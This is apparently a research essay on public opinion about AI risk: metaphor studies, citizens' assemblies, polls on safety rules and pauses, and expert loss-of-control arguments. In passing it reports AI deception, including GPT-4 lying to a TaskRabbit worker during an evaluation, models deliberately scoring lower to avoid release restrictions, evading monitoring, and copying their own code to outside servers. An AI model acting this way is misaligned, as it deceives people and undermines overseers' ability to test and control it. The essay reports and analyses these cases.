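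People may underrate their influence. Sartori and Bocca's *Minding the gap(s)* (2022), which reports a survey at the University of Bologna using the same eight narratives, gives an example from the European Union. In 2015 the EU widened the powers to restrict genetically modified crops. Sartori and Bocca attribute the change to consumers' growing sense of risk, since no new scientific evidence supported it.

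### First thoughts and metaphors

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Two coders sorted the answers independently. Nearly half were general remarks about technology, and the most common single word was "robots", which about 29 per cent of the sample mentioned. The researchers were especially interested in two frames. Some 13 per cent of respondents described AI as a *Pandora's box*, a technology whose effects run out of control, and 9 per cent as *social progress*, a way of solving problems and improving life. In news stories from the same months, social progress was the more common frame, appearing in 55 per cent of the coverage, compared with 33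 per cent for Pandora's box.

Among the Pandora's box answers, takeover or the end of the world came up 56 times, or in about 3 per cent of the sample, followed by surveillance and lost jobs. Regulation was not among the common answers. But these were only people's first thoughts, and those who didn't mention regulators may still want them.

Another 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. These respondents were neither more nor less supportive of AI than others with similar backgrounds and media habits. Those who used a Pandora's box frame, saying that AI would get out of hand, were less supportive by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and those who used a social progress frame were more supportive by about 0.4 points. People who watched a lot of science fiction mentioned it more often but were no more likely to use either frame.

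Brewer and colleagues reinterviewed 1,205 of the same people that autumn. Regular followers of technology news had become more favourable to AI. Science fiction viewing made no difference on its own, although enthusiasts who also talked a lot about technology tended to become less favourable. Combinations of this kind explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in attitudes, which is too little to support strong conclusions. The attitude scale also covers support for developing AI, funding it and not banning it, which is different from support for oversight, since someone who wants more AI research may also want strict safety tests.

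Asking for a comparison gets richer answers than asking for a first thought. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had about a thousand Americans complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. The samples closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The researchers removed answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20.

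The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain (10 per cent each), a search engine (9), an assistant and a robot (8 each) and a computer (7). The robots included the Terminator. A library, a genie, a child, a teacher and a friend were less common. Gods accounted for 1 per cent and thieves for half a per cent. Tools, search engines, assistants and computers, all familiar from everyday work, made up about a third of the metaphors.

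Robots came up in 25 per cent of the British definitions, 29 per cent of the American first thoughts in 2020 and 8 per cent of the American metaphors. These studies asked people for different things, so the lower share among the metaphors is not good evidence that ChatGPT made people less likely to picture robots, and within the metaphor study comparisons with robots became more common over time.

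Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. To measure human-likeness, they had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher", so "teacher" counts as human-like. For warmth and competence, they measured how close each metaphor's meaning was to lists of words associated with each quality. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent and average warmth by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. People more often compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines.

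The warmth score should be interpreted with some caution. One participant compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but may suddenly bite, and the method scored this as warm. A rise in the score therefore shows that people increasingly describe AI in the language of companionship, and some may do so as a warning.

The metaphors people gave were associated with their attitudes to AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI together explained 12 per cent of the variation in how far people trusted AI, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 per cent. The results for willingness to use AI were similar. Warm and competent metaphors were associated with trust, as were "brain" and "god", while "thief" was associated with distrust. Women trusted AI less than men did. Older people and people of colour trusted it more than younger and white people, which surprised the researchers.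 All three groups gave more human-like metaphors, so picturing AI as human-like isn't reliably associated with trusting it.

The study can't show whether thinking of AI as a friend makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it are more likely to call it a friend, and Cheng and colleagues make no causal claim. They also measured trust in AI, not trust in an overseer, which could well move in the opposite direction, since few people feel that their friends need inspecting. Metaphors may matter more for which kind of control seems fitting. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus favoured rehabilitation more than those who read about it as a beast. Similarly, picturing AI as a tool might lead people to favour product standards, and picturing it as a thief might lead them to favour the courts, but the researchers didn't ask participants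 about either.

### What people can imagine and what they expect

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none of them studying technical subjects. Half of the interviews took place in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT's release. The students described a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and said separately what they thought would actually happen. Vicsek and Pinter call the extreme futures *imagination* and the predictions *expectation*. The distinction is useful because someone may be able to describe a war against robots in detail without believing it will happen.

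Students readily described bad futures, including cities in flames, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. Some just named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it anyway.

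Students' descriptions of a good future were mostly short and vague. They hoped for better healthcare, or for robots that would wash the dishes, and often described a present-day home with more gadgets in it. Only a few could name a film that helped them picture a good future. More than half said the bad future was easier to talk about.

Their expectations were much calmer. Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six found it entirely unrealistic. The rest thought it exaggerated real problems, and they tended to place the very bad outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few had grown fonder of AI because the films seemed unfair to it. In the second round of interviews, students drew more on their own experience with chatbots and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions.

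Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the vivid bad futures and the vague good ones the "AI futures imagination gap". They argue that people need shared pictures of a good future to debate what they want and work towards it. Films offer many plots about disaster and hardly any about success, so citizens know what they fear but have trouble saying what they would prefer. This reduces the politics of AI to preventing harm, which may narrow democratic choice. As a remedy, Vicsek and Pinter favour *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

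The interviews are much better evidence for the gap than for the conclusion. Sixty students in one capital are too few and too alike to represent a public, as Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge. The main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the interviews were about futures, while a study of democratic choice would have to observe people choosing something. The interviews also did not compare AI with another subject. The same students might have been just as vague about a wonderful future for cities or medicine because, as one of them remarked, a world where everyone is satisfied offers little drama. And voters can choose between a strict testing law and a lax one without a vision of utopia.

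The gap could even help oversight, because audits and pauses are meant to prevent harm, and people who picture many kinds of harm have many reasons to support them. But two of the findings suggest otherwise. Few people will give up much today to prevent a disaster they expect in two centuries. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, and a regulator who warns about loss of control could easily get that reaction.

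In the answers that Vicsek and Pinter quote, students imagine AI either overthrowing humanity or doing housework, and no inspector appears in either future. Air passengers can picture an official with the authority to ground a plane, but the students don't seem to have an equivalent picture for AI. This might affect whether people accept an unwelcome oversight decision more than the shortage of optimistic visions of AI does.

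### What people propose when they deliberate

A citizens' assembly in Switzerland suggests that people can decide what they want from AI even if positive pictures of it are scarce. In November 2025, a university centre in Lausanne brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they learned about AI, chose the issues that mattered to them and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans, and support for people whose careers AI disrupts. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". They asked for limits on what AI systems may decide by themselves and wanted everyone to remain free not to use AI.

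So ordinary people can say what they want from AI, given time, information and a facilitator. The format helped because it was designed to produce proposals. One of them was long-term funding for research, which the hosts probably welcomed. The participants were also unusual. Of the 7,000 people the organisers wrote to, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for all four days.

In the questionnaire, 31 per cent of respondents said that the Swiss government should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, and 27 per cent did not know who should. The assembly eventually asked for a specific office. This difference may reflect a move from a vague wish for control to support for a particular overseer, but the 40 assembly members were not a cross-section of the 734 respondents, and their proposals do not show how much their views had changed.

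*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, gives a clearer sign of a shift in views. It reports on a forum held the same month on AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, read balanced briefing papers, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They preferred to give agents low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. During the discussions they became open to the riskier uses too, on condition that there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta, Microsoft and other companies took part in the initiative, and they benefit from a finding that safeguards make people more willing to use their products. Approving actions is also a control held by the user, so the forum leaves open whether participants would accept an outside body that could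 take the product away.

In May 2026, California opened its AI consultation to every resident through *Engaged California*, the state's programme for gathering public views online. Support was strongest for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). One participant wanted companies to "open up their black box". These practical demands don't depend on a story about rebellious machines. But people who volunteer their views to a state website are likely to care more about AI than most, and the governor who announced the results already had an AI policy that they could be used to support.

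Some would give such groups the power to make decisions. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues that a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity, and independent of both AI companies and national governments, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Its members might well accept a pause after debating it for days, but everyone else would learn of it from the news and would have to be persuaded that a group of strangers had the right to decide.

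## Popular stories compared with expert arguments about AI risk

The students in Budapest could describe a war against robots in some detail, though few of them expected one. Researchers who warn that people could lose control of AI rarely mean such a war. An audit based on the researchers' argument will therefore seem odd to anyone who pictures AI risk as a robot war from a film.

### The argument, step by step

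The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) defines *loss of control* as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the case for worrying about this in six premises, while *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI manifesto, organises its case around five points. In its simplest form, the argument has four steps.

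The expert argument begins with training, which can produce goals that nobody intended. Engineers reward some of a modern AI model's outputs over others and adjust the model until it scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and more than one goal may earn the same score. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned identical rewards, so researchers could not tell from the scores which goal the agent had learned. The reward can also measure the wrong thing. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

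The second step in the argument is that AI becomes more capable, which matters because a wrong goal in a weak system is only a nuisance. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against even the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models can now complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That figure was about an hour in March 2025. A more capable system is also better at working out intermediate steps, and staying switched on is a useful step towards almost any goal. Carlsmith argues that this gives a system with the wrong objectives a reason to seek power over people.

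Third, tests can miss the problem. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they were running. An AI model could behave in a similar way without anyone programming it to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual when told that a high score would restrict their release. Developers can penalise such evasions during training, but this may only teach the model to evade the monitoring as well.

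The last step in the argument is that some errors may be irreversible. Companies normally withdraw a faulty product and fix it, but an AI system is hard to withdraw once it has copied itself to outside computers or a power grid has come to depend on it. The harm an error causes therefore depends on where people put the system, what it can reach and what they permit it to do. This step has the least evidence. In one laboratory study, a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own code to new servers, which falls far short of surviving a determined effort to remove it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that no system could yet combine the necessary abilities over a long period in the real world.

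Because the conclusion requires all four steps, small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 66 per cent overall. At 70 per cent a step the result is 24 per cent, and at 40 per cent it is below 3 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest how well-informed people can read the same experiments and reach very different estimates. Bensinger and colleagues quote two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of the field. He would tell governments there is a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but his personal estimate is more than 50 per cent.

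The expert arguments do not require a machine to hate anyone. Bengio and colleagues define dangerous capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. Deception, for instance, means behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The system does not need a robot body either, because software with an internet connection and a bank account can pay people to do things for it.

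### The same danger as a film

In a typical film about dangerous AI, a machine becomes conscious, turns against its makers and starts a war. This plot differs from expert arguments about AI risk on nearly every point.

| | Standard film | Expert argument |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One machine, or one network with an army of robots | One or many software systems, sometimes with human helpers |
| Cause | It becomes conscious and rebels | Training produces a goal nobody intended, and people give the system access |
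| Speed | Sudden war | Unknown: perhaps sudden, perhaps over years |
| Evidence | The attack, which everyone can see | Test results and activity logs, which may mislead |
| Remedy | Ban such machines, or reach the off switch in time | Evaluation before release, monitoring afterwards, outside audits |

The film's remedy makes sense if the danger is obvious, but an off switch is of little use when nobody has noticed a problem. Evaluations, monitoring and audits are ways to notice one. There may also be no single machine to switch off. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loss of control could involve many systems and happen gradually, as AI gains economic, cultural and governmental influence. People could also cause it on purpose. Bengio and colleagues mention malicious people and users so attached to an AI system that they want to free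 it from its restrictions.

The expert argument can also lead to stronger measures than audits. Someone who finds all four steps close to certain has little reason to settle for testing, and Bensinger and colleagues call for an "aggressive policy response". Film heroes switch off a machine that has already attacked, but MIRI's off switch would stop companies before any machine had misbehaved.

### Experts who doubt the argument

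Some critics deny that an AI system would try to preserve itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that a person sent to fetch a cup of coffee does not accumulate the world's resources to make sure of getting it. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* adds that language models have learned to reason largely by imitating people, and do not seem to maximise anything. This is a good objection to the older picture of a machine that pursues one goal at any cost. It is weaker against the coin example, in which an agent learned the wrong habit. Models that imitate people may also learn to lie.

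In the same Quanta essay, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and can fail. He may well be right, but the loss-of-control argument is about what a system does. If a system copies itself elsewhere, the copy exists whether or not the system minds being deleted. Mitchell accepts a similar point when she warns that a model with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

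Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different kind of doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they dispute that capability turns directly into power over society. Drug discovery may speed up, for example, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials. In their view, the pace will depend on human and organisational change, and forecasters who expect superintelligence to overcome every such limit fail to account for most of society.

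Kapoor and colleagues also question predictions that AI will soon improve itself at explosive speed. They agree that progress has been rapid on tasks whose results are easy to check, and most evaluations behind those predictions use such tasks. But when they first tested leading AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Such results go out of date quickly, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models. They still want defences, including some that don't depend on giving AI the right goals. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

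Their point matters most for the fourth step, because a system can do irreversible damage only through the access it obtains. But many of the obstacles they rely on are human decisions, and Bengio and colleagues note that competition pushes companies to relax safeguards that take time or money. A hospital that requires a doctor to sign every AI diagnosis this year may drop the requirement next year because a cheaper hospital has done so. Researchers can study whether such obstacles hold, and Kapoor and colleagues intend to.

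The two sides are closer on oversight than their rhetoric suggests. Both want better measurement of what AI systems can do, but they disagree more about pauses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor described AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures, and warned that such measures would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues granted that slowing down can provide valuable time, but criticised people who treat it as the main way to stay safe.

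### How a test became a tale

A test that experts ran on GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, has long circulated as a popular story. In autumn 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an American television audience that GPT-4 had needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines. In Harari's version, the model went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve the puzzle. When the worker wondered whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and "the human was duped". One of the hosts called this terrifying.

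Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, a record of the test by the organisation that ran it, shows a good deal more human help. The researchers told the model to hire a person and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card. The model had no working browser, so a researcher did its clicking and typing. The worker first created an account for the model on a CAPTCHA-solving service, and then the model got stuck on another CAPTCHA while logging in. It proposed handing the puzzle to a copy of itself, so a researcher replaced that idea with a hint to ask the worker again.

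GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. Then it wrote the line about its eyesight. The worker believed the excuse and sent a solution, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model submitted it, so the model didn't get in, and the researchers ended the test.

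Quanta Magazine calls Harari's account "wildly misleading", and about the planning it was. Harari did not invent it, however. OpenAI had published nearly the same version in its own safety document for GPT-4, which left out the prompts and the human help. Quanta suspects that companies like such stories because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. The essay in turn plays down the lie, explaining that a chatbot produces plausible text and that poor eyesight is a plausible reason for not solving a CAPTCHA. That explains the choice of excuse quite well. It does not explain away the reasoning that came before, which the essay leaves out. (Quanta also had to correct its own account of how the researchers had guided the model.)

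The episode is modest but real evidence for the loss-of-control argument. It shows that a 2023 model, given a task and a false identity, could deceive someone to get on with the task. It provides almost no evidence about whether a model would set out to do so unasked. The researchers deliberately helped the model to see what models slightly better than GPT-4 might be able to do.

The retellings also leave out the evaluator, the Alignment Research Center. Harari mentions only OpenAI. Robert Wright, in a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), quotes the model's reasoning but credits the finding to researchers at Microsoft. Because the Alignment Research Center was an outside body testing a company's model, the story is one of the best-known results of AI oversight so far. Yet people who heard it on television learned only that a machine had tricked a man, and weren't told that anyone had been testing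 the machine.

### What experts and the public worry about

Differences between popular stories and expert arguments would matter less if the public and experts wanted the same things. The largest direct comparison of their views is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and weighted the sample to represent the population. Between August and October, it put many of the same questions to 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. The expert answers represent only the people who replied.

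| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
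| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that US regulation will be too lax than too strict | 56% | about 60% |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

The gaps between experts and the public are large on enthusiasm and small on regulation. Some experts who expect AI to benefit the country evidently also want stricter rules for it. Most people in both groups doubt that the government will regulate AI effectively, which again shows that people can support rules while distrusting the overseer. Experts also disagree among themselves. A positive effect on the country is expected by 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women, so the headline figure depends partly on who goes to AI conferences. Sixty per cent of university experts distrust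 companies' handling of AI, compared with 39 per cent of experts in industry.

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, the chapter on this subject, covers specific worries about jobs, human connection, misinformation, impersonation, misuse of data, bias and people's poor understanding of what AI can do, but not loss of control. The survey therefore can't be used to compare the film with the argument, despite its size.

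*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the film. It reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and a representative sample of 825 American adults, whether machines could have *subjective experience*, the ability to perceive and feel from one's own point of view. The two groups gave similar forecasts. The researchers' median estimates were a 1 per cent chance that such systems already existed, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's were 5, 30 and 60 per cent.

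They differed more about what to do. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers split almost evenly, with 41 per cent in favour and 40 against. Most researchers (66 per cent) opposed a government ban, but the public was divided, with 41 per cent opposed and 31 per cent in favour. These differences conflict with the near agreement McClain and colleagues found, perhaps because researchers see less need for rules about machines they think don't exist yet. Support was higher in both groups for developers to start adding safeguards now (85 per cent of the public and 68 per cent of researchers), although the question didn't specify against what.

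About 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. So even people who build AI commonly link consciousness with danger, as the films do. They may have a reason, since a machine that could suffer might have more cause to resist its owners. But anyone who thinks only a conscious machine could be dangerous will find it hard to take seriously an audit of one that is obviously not conscious.

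Newer studies suggest that both groups have many worries outside this debate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 international experts. Participants picked their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 risks. Only 27 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and just under 24 per cent chose the concentration of power, which came second. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe and recruited largely through mailing lists and social media. They found that 31 per cent of practitioners, but only 4 per cent of the public, thought companies should be allowed to train AI on public material without the copyright holders' explicit consent. The sample is too informal to give exact figures, but the gap is wide, and it concerns copyright, an issue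 that neither a film about killer robots nor an argument about loss of control would bring to mind.

### Does fiction distort policy?

Critics say that decades of science fiction about murderous computers have taught people to expect the wrong danger. Frightened voters might then demand a pause or a strict licensing system, which can be hard to undo because people soon come to see existing rules as normal. Fiction may also lead people to take a real danger less seriously because it sounds like a film, as the Budapest interviews suggested.

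The Pew figures are evidence against the claim that films created the public's demand for AI regulation. If films had created it, experts, who know the technology and are far less worried about it, should want much less regulation than the public does, but they want nearly as much. This evidence is not decisive, because experts watch films too and may have quite different rules in mind, but it puts the burden of proof on those who think the public's wishes come from films.

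Lawmakers who have addressed loss of control have also followed expert arguments more closely than popular stories. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes two examples. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that the companies covered must assess and reduce. Neither measure bans AI for becoming conscious. Fiction may still have helped put loss of control on the agenda, but if so, lawmakers did not panic and instead introduced duties such as incident reporting.

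Defenders of fiction can also point out that the technical argument owes something to a novel. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a society destroys its machines for fear of what they might become. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited the book the one time he raised the possibility of losing control of machines, in a piece published after his death. The idea's origin in fiction doesn't make it false, and most voters will never read a technical report.

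Some popular stories illustrate the expert arguments well. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, an enchanted broom with no malice fetches water as ordered and floods the house because the apprentice never learned how to stop it. In *2001*, the computer turns on the crew when they plan to disconnect it. *Ex Machina* is about an evaluation that fails because Ava, the AI being tested, works out what her examiner wants to see and uses him to escape.

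The charge is more convincing about remedies. Ava's examiner works for the company that built her, the test takes place at the owner's private estate, and nobody outside knows about it. A viewer can learn from the film that a clever machine might fool its tester, and may well conclude that testing is pointless. The story has no second tester, no published record and no authority that could have stopped the project, so the viewer has to learn about these safeguards elsewhere.

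## Polls on regulation, safety standards and pauses

Most Americans want AI systems to be tested. In polls from 2025 and 2026, large majorities said that AI companies should have to follow safety rules, and most said that AI was moving too fast. Far fewer trusted the companies, the political parties or the federal government to handle AI. The size of these majorities depends on how pollsters word their questions, and a change of wording can turn minority support for a pause into majority support.

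### American opinion in late 2026

Quinnipiac University polled American adults about AI in September 2026, soon after warnings about "rogue" AI agents had made the news. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are probably a better guide to public worry, since it is easy to be somewhat concerned about anything that could happen.

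Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents. Americans evidently take seriously the idea that AI could escape human control, but most worry more about people misusing it. An auditor who tested AI systems only for loss of control would miss the public's larger worry.

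AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in the same week, between 24 and 28 September. According to its report *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Majorities of both parties said "too fast", but the share was larger among Democrats (76 per cent) than Republicans (54 per cent).

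*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. One respondent, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, described a future that would affect his own job, saying he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate.

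Polls don't clearly show whether Americans have turned against AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year before. In September, Quinnipiac's figure was 53 per cent.

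Wording probably explains much of the gap between Gallup's and Quinnipiac's results. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent do. Quinnipiac's published results have no such middle answer, and its question is about people's own lives, while Gallup's is about society. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021 but almost unchanged since 2024. A journalist can therefore cite a reputable pollster to report a sharp turn against AI, a return to the mood of 2023 or no recent change.

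Familiar stories can't easily explain the swings in opinion. *The Terminator* was as well known in 2025 as in 2026, so if opinion shifted by several points, something else must have caused it, such as news about jobs or people's own experience with chatbots. The old stories may still affect how people interpret the news.

### Safety rules at the price of speed

Support for safety rules is high even when pollsters mention a drawback. In each poll below, respondents weighed rules against speed, innovation or a lighter form of control. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on America's technological competition with other countries. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll of registered voters. Rutgers University's *Americans Use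 Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) covers Americans generally, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters recruited from online panels on 10 and 11 June. The institute calls its research independent, but it also campaigns for stricter AI policy.

| Poll | Choice | Stricter option | Looser option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Support or oppose requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows AI development | 86% | 9% |
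| Vigers and Lall | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
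| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |

The stricter option wins every time, but by a smaller margin when the wording suggests government involvement. Hardly anyone opposes caution, but "strict regulation" suggests inspectors and fines, and a quarter of Americans would rather have as little regulation as possible. The Gallup wording is also easy to agree with, because "maintain" implies that the rules already exist, and Gallup didn't ask respondents which rules they had in mind.

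Slower development is also an odd drawback to mention in these polls, because most of the public thinks AI is developing too fast. People who already want AI to slow down would see it as another advantage of a rule. This objection applies less to the Gallup survey, where 79 per cent of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 per cent wanted to keep the rules, at least 59 per cent must have held both views, and for them a slowdown is a drawback. The Fox News question explicitly mentions China, and respondents still chose the careful option by four to one. Americans thus seem willing to risk some national advantage for safety. None of the five questions mentions anything that respondents would have to give up themselves.

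### How wording changes support for a pause

Support for a pause varies much more. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) also reports a preference for slowing AI development but not stopping it.

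The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, published a much higher figure. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of them support an immediate pause until safety is proven. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress described a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to more than 1,300 likely voters. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would ban superintelligent AI. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to the news site Common Dreams.

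| Poll | What respondents could say | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Choose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Choose stopping powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, from four options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Choose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% |
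| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | just under two-thirds |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Agree or disagree with a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | more than two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it | 82% |

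Some of these questions are about powerful systems and others are about machines smarter than any human, which fewer people expect to use soon. The samples and dates also differ. But the most important difference is whether respondents must give up a milder option to choose a pause.

Quinnipiac's respondents could choose only one option, so anyone who would accept a pause but preferred a slowdown was counted as wanting a slowdown. Suppose three-quarters of the 47 per cent who chose to slow down would also support a pause if asked about it alone. Adding the 30 per cent who wanted to stop would bring support to 65 per cent, about what Bryson Gillette found, so public opinion may well have been much the same in both polls.

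Bryson Gillette asked people to rate each approach separately, so they could support as many as they liked, and some supported approaches that contradict each other. Among respondents who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development had the most support. Since more than half supported each, some must have supported both. Support in this kind of poll means that a person finds an idea acceptable, or likes the sound of it, and not that they would choose it over the alternatives.

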